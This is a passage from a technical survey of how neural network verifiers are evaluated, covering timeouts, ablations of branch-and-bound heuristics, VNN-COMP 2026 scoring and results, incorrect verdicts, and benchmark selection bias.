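which holds when $s$ is above about 0.74. Such a high share is plausible, because α,β-CROWN normally begins with an attack, so the timeouts are mostly images on which the attack failed. The published figures don't settle the question.

The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap, but their rankings are less doubtful. If both networks in a pair are robust on the same share of their timed-out inputs, whatever that share is, the standard network stays ahead at 8/255 and the wide one on TinyImageNet.

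Some researchers leave timeouts out of their percentages. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of how to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, gives α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reports robustness as a percentage of the instances that the verifier resolved. In the main results, between 1% and 5% of instances timed out, depending on the network. With 5% timeouts, a reported robustness of 80% could mean anything from 76% to 81% of all instances. That range hardly matters here, but 14% timeouts would widen it to 14 percentage points.

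Certified accuracy also doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy the network has lost. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most papers on certified training do not say what they tuned for. Some researchers tuned for certified accuracy alone, others for the sum of certified and ordinary accuracy, and each usually published a single configuration. Kaulen and colleagues recommend comparing Pareto fronts instead. A Pareto front contains the configurations that no other configuration matches or beats on both measures. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, for example, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy and the standard network has higher certified accuracy, so neither beats the other on both measures.

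### Testing one heuristic at a time

An ablation runs the same tool on the same instances with and without one component. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses an ablation to test a new order for exploring subproblems. The baseline uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons but explores the tree of subproblems level by level, so any difference on the 552 test problems comes from the order.

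The paper also compares its tool with α,β-CROWN, which has its own bounds, splitting rules and attacks. That comparison can help users choose which program to run, but it doesn't show whether the new order helped, because a tool with a good order and weak bounds may lose to one with a poor order and strong bounds.

An ablation can also show that a heuristic works for a different reason than its name suggests. When Davis and colleagues added lookahead to BaBSR on the computer-systems problems, the average time fell from 127.1 to 114.9 seconds, with 80 instances solved in both cases. When they switched off the inference that marks a neuron as stable if both halves of a trial split agree on it, the average rose to 147.6 seconds, slower than with no lookahead. On these problems, the gain came from the inference, not from choosing better neurons. On the NAP benchmark, switching off the inference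 made no difference to the number of solved instances, so the choice of neurons must have helped there.

Results from one tool may not carry over to another. For example, lookahead had a much smaller effect on the number of instances solved by α,β-CROWN. An ablation must also keep the question the same. DLV's comparison of neuron limits did not, because each limit defined a different region.

### How VNN-COMP scores whole tools

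VNN-COMP's organisers give a tool 10 points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each incorrect one. They divide the tool's total on each benchmark by the best tool's total and multiply by 100, counting a negative total as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues write that the organisers no longer give a speed bonus, so an answer after one second earns as much as one just before the time limit.

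Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. The cersyve benchmark has 12 instances and safeNLP has 1,080, and the best tools solved every instance in both, so one correct answer on cersyve counted as much as 90 on safeNLP.

In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. Besides the tools described in earlier sections, the entrants included Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent; nnenum, which uses star sets; and Agate, an early version of a new tool. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for this track.

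| Tool | Score | Solved | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
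| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but ranked below both. It entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest, while NNV entered 19. Bright's seventh place reflects the range of networks it supports more than its performance on them.

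Vibecheck solved 92% of the instances, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN, whose methods go back to 2018. Vibecheck's two developers wrote it with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines methods from earlier verifiers, including zonotopes, star sets and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU that the team describes as "maybe new". A coding agent can therefore help two people build a competitive verifier quickly, at least for benchmarks that are already public. The score doesn't include speed, and Vibecheck was slower on most VGG16 instances, taking about 35 seconds compared with about 9 for α,β-CROWN.

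### Incorrect results

A single error can visibly change the scores. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect answer, for 440 points. Vibecheck gave only 53 correct answers but made no mistakes, and it won the benchmark with 530 points. Without that error, α,β-CROWN's overall lead would have been about 93 points instead of 65.

The penalties also kept NeuralSAT out of third place. Of its 94 incorrect results, 86 were on safeNLP, where it had 963 correct answers but scored zero because its total was negative. Without those penalties, it would have earned 89.2 points on safeNLP and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. The penalties are also capped, because a negative total counts as zero. NeuralSAT's total was already negative after 65 errors, so the last 21 did not lower its score.

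As in 2025, the incorrect results include "unsafe" verdicts without a valid counterexample, which are far less dangerous than false "safe" verdicts. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. On safeNLP, Agate had 661 incorrect results, but other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 instances, so nearly all 661 verdicts were probably correct.

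The error by α,β-CROWN was almost certainly of this kind too, since no tool had an accepted answer for that instance. Only a valid counterexample from another tool could have exposed a false "safe" verdict. The published tables don't separate the two kinds of error for NeuralSAT, nnenum, SuperSimple and ACT.

### How far a tool gets without splitting

SuperSimple, Kaulen's baseline, never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that splitting is essential for proofs but adds little to the search for counterexamples.

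The totals exaggerate the difference because SuperSimple has results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs. SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples and 34% as many proofs. Two of the 16, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, leave out images for which plain CROWN bounds are enough, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Without those two, it found 41% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. The counterexample figure depends heavily on safeNLP, which accounts for 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 counterexamples. On the other 15 benchmarks together, SuperSimple found 81% as many as α,β-CROWN.

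The two tools also differ in much more than splitting. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes and exact solvers, and it ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on a machine without one. SuperSimple's 14 incorrect results were all on SAT ReLU, and they are too few to change the overall comparison.

The lookahead experiments give a cleaner estimate of what splitting contributes, because everything else stayed the same and Davis and colleagues recorded which instances α,β-CROWN could solve only with branch and bound. With its usual splitting rule, the tool solved 617 instances across six image classifiers. The initial attack and the bounds without splitting were not enough for 411 of these, or two-thirds. Excluding the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the share across the remaining four was 55%.

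Splitting matters more on some benchmarks than on others. On MalBeWare, which tests malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances. On NN4Sys, which uses networks from computer systems, it proved 26 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 194. Kaulen also intends the tool to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between modern verifiers, and MalBeWare seems to be one.

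### How the choice of instances affects the results

Benchmark designers often remove instances that are too easy, which makes the remaining ones more informative about new methods but less typical. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and nearly all those on which PGD attacks succeeded. α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the remaining 200 instances, but that figure doesn't estimate how often it would succeed on ordinary images.

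Removing the unsafe instances also makes false "safe" verdicts very hard to detect. ACT reported all 200 instances as safe, typically in about one second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them safe and timed out on the rest. Since no tool produced a counterexample, ACT received 100 points and α,β-CROWN only 61.5. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether ACT's verdicts are correct. They may be, but Marabou's identical verdicts in 2023 proved unsound. If ACT's verdicts did not count, α,β-CROWN would score 100, and Vibecheck would score 90 instead of 55.5. The benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

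The Challenging Certified Training benchmark has a different bias, because Kaulen selected its 60 instances by how long α,β-CROWN took to run. For each network, he chose two instances that it solved within 10 seconds, two that needed up to 100 seconds, three that needed up to 1,000, and three on which it timed out. α,β-CROWN could therefore solve 42 of the 60 given enough time, and he did not select any for being solvable by another tool. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of them, but no proofs.

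Benchmark designers also set the time limits, which range from 20 seconds per instance on safeNLP to many minutes on VGG16. The CORA team chose a short limit for its benchmark to encourage fast verification, arguing that a run of several days is often hard to justify. Lengthening the limit shifts the advantage from tools that compute bounds quickly to tools that search efficiently.

Benchmarks are often designed by people who also build verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and at least six more came from people involved in other entries. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't mean that the benchmarks are unfair, but designers are more likely to propose problems that their own methods can handle. On LSNC-ReLU, one of the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks, α,β-CROWN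 and Vibecheck both solved all 80 instances, while no other tool proved a single property.

Developers can also adjust their tools to each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues explain that participants in 2025 had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. However, many benchmarks return every year with the same networks, and 15 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026 had a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names. NNV's developers tailor its methods to the benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without tuning. The competition treats both the same way, so a high score may show that a tool works well in general or that its developers know the benchmarks well. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

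### Assessments outside the competition

König, Bosman and colleagues tried to avoid the effect of such tuning in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024). They tested several verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would, without adjustments by the developers. No verifier was best on all instances, and a user could solve more by combining several. The study predates many of the methods in current tools, but the competition's totals still cannot show whether two tools solve the same instances.

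Kaulen has since worked on two practical obstacles for such users. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses how much computation complete verification takes, and *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026) addresses the difficulty of finding good settings. Kaulen cites both obstacles as reasons for creating SuperSimple, which is meant to show what someone without special expertise or hardware can achieve. It solved 46% of the regular instances in 2026, about half as many as the two leading tools.
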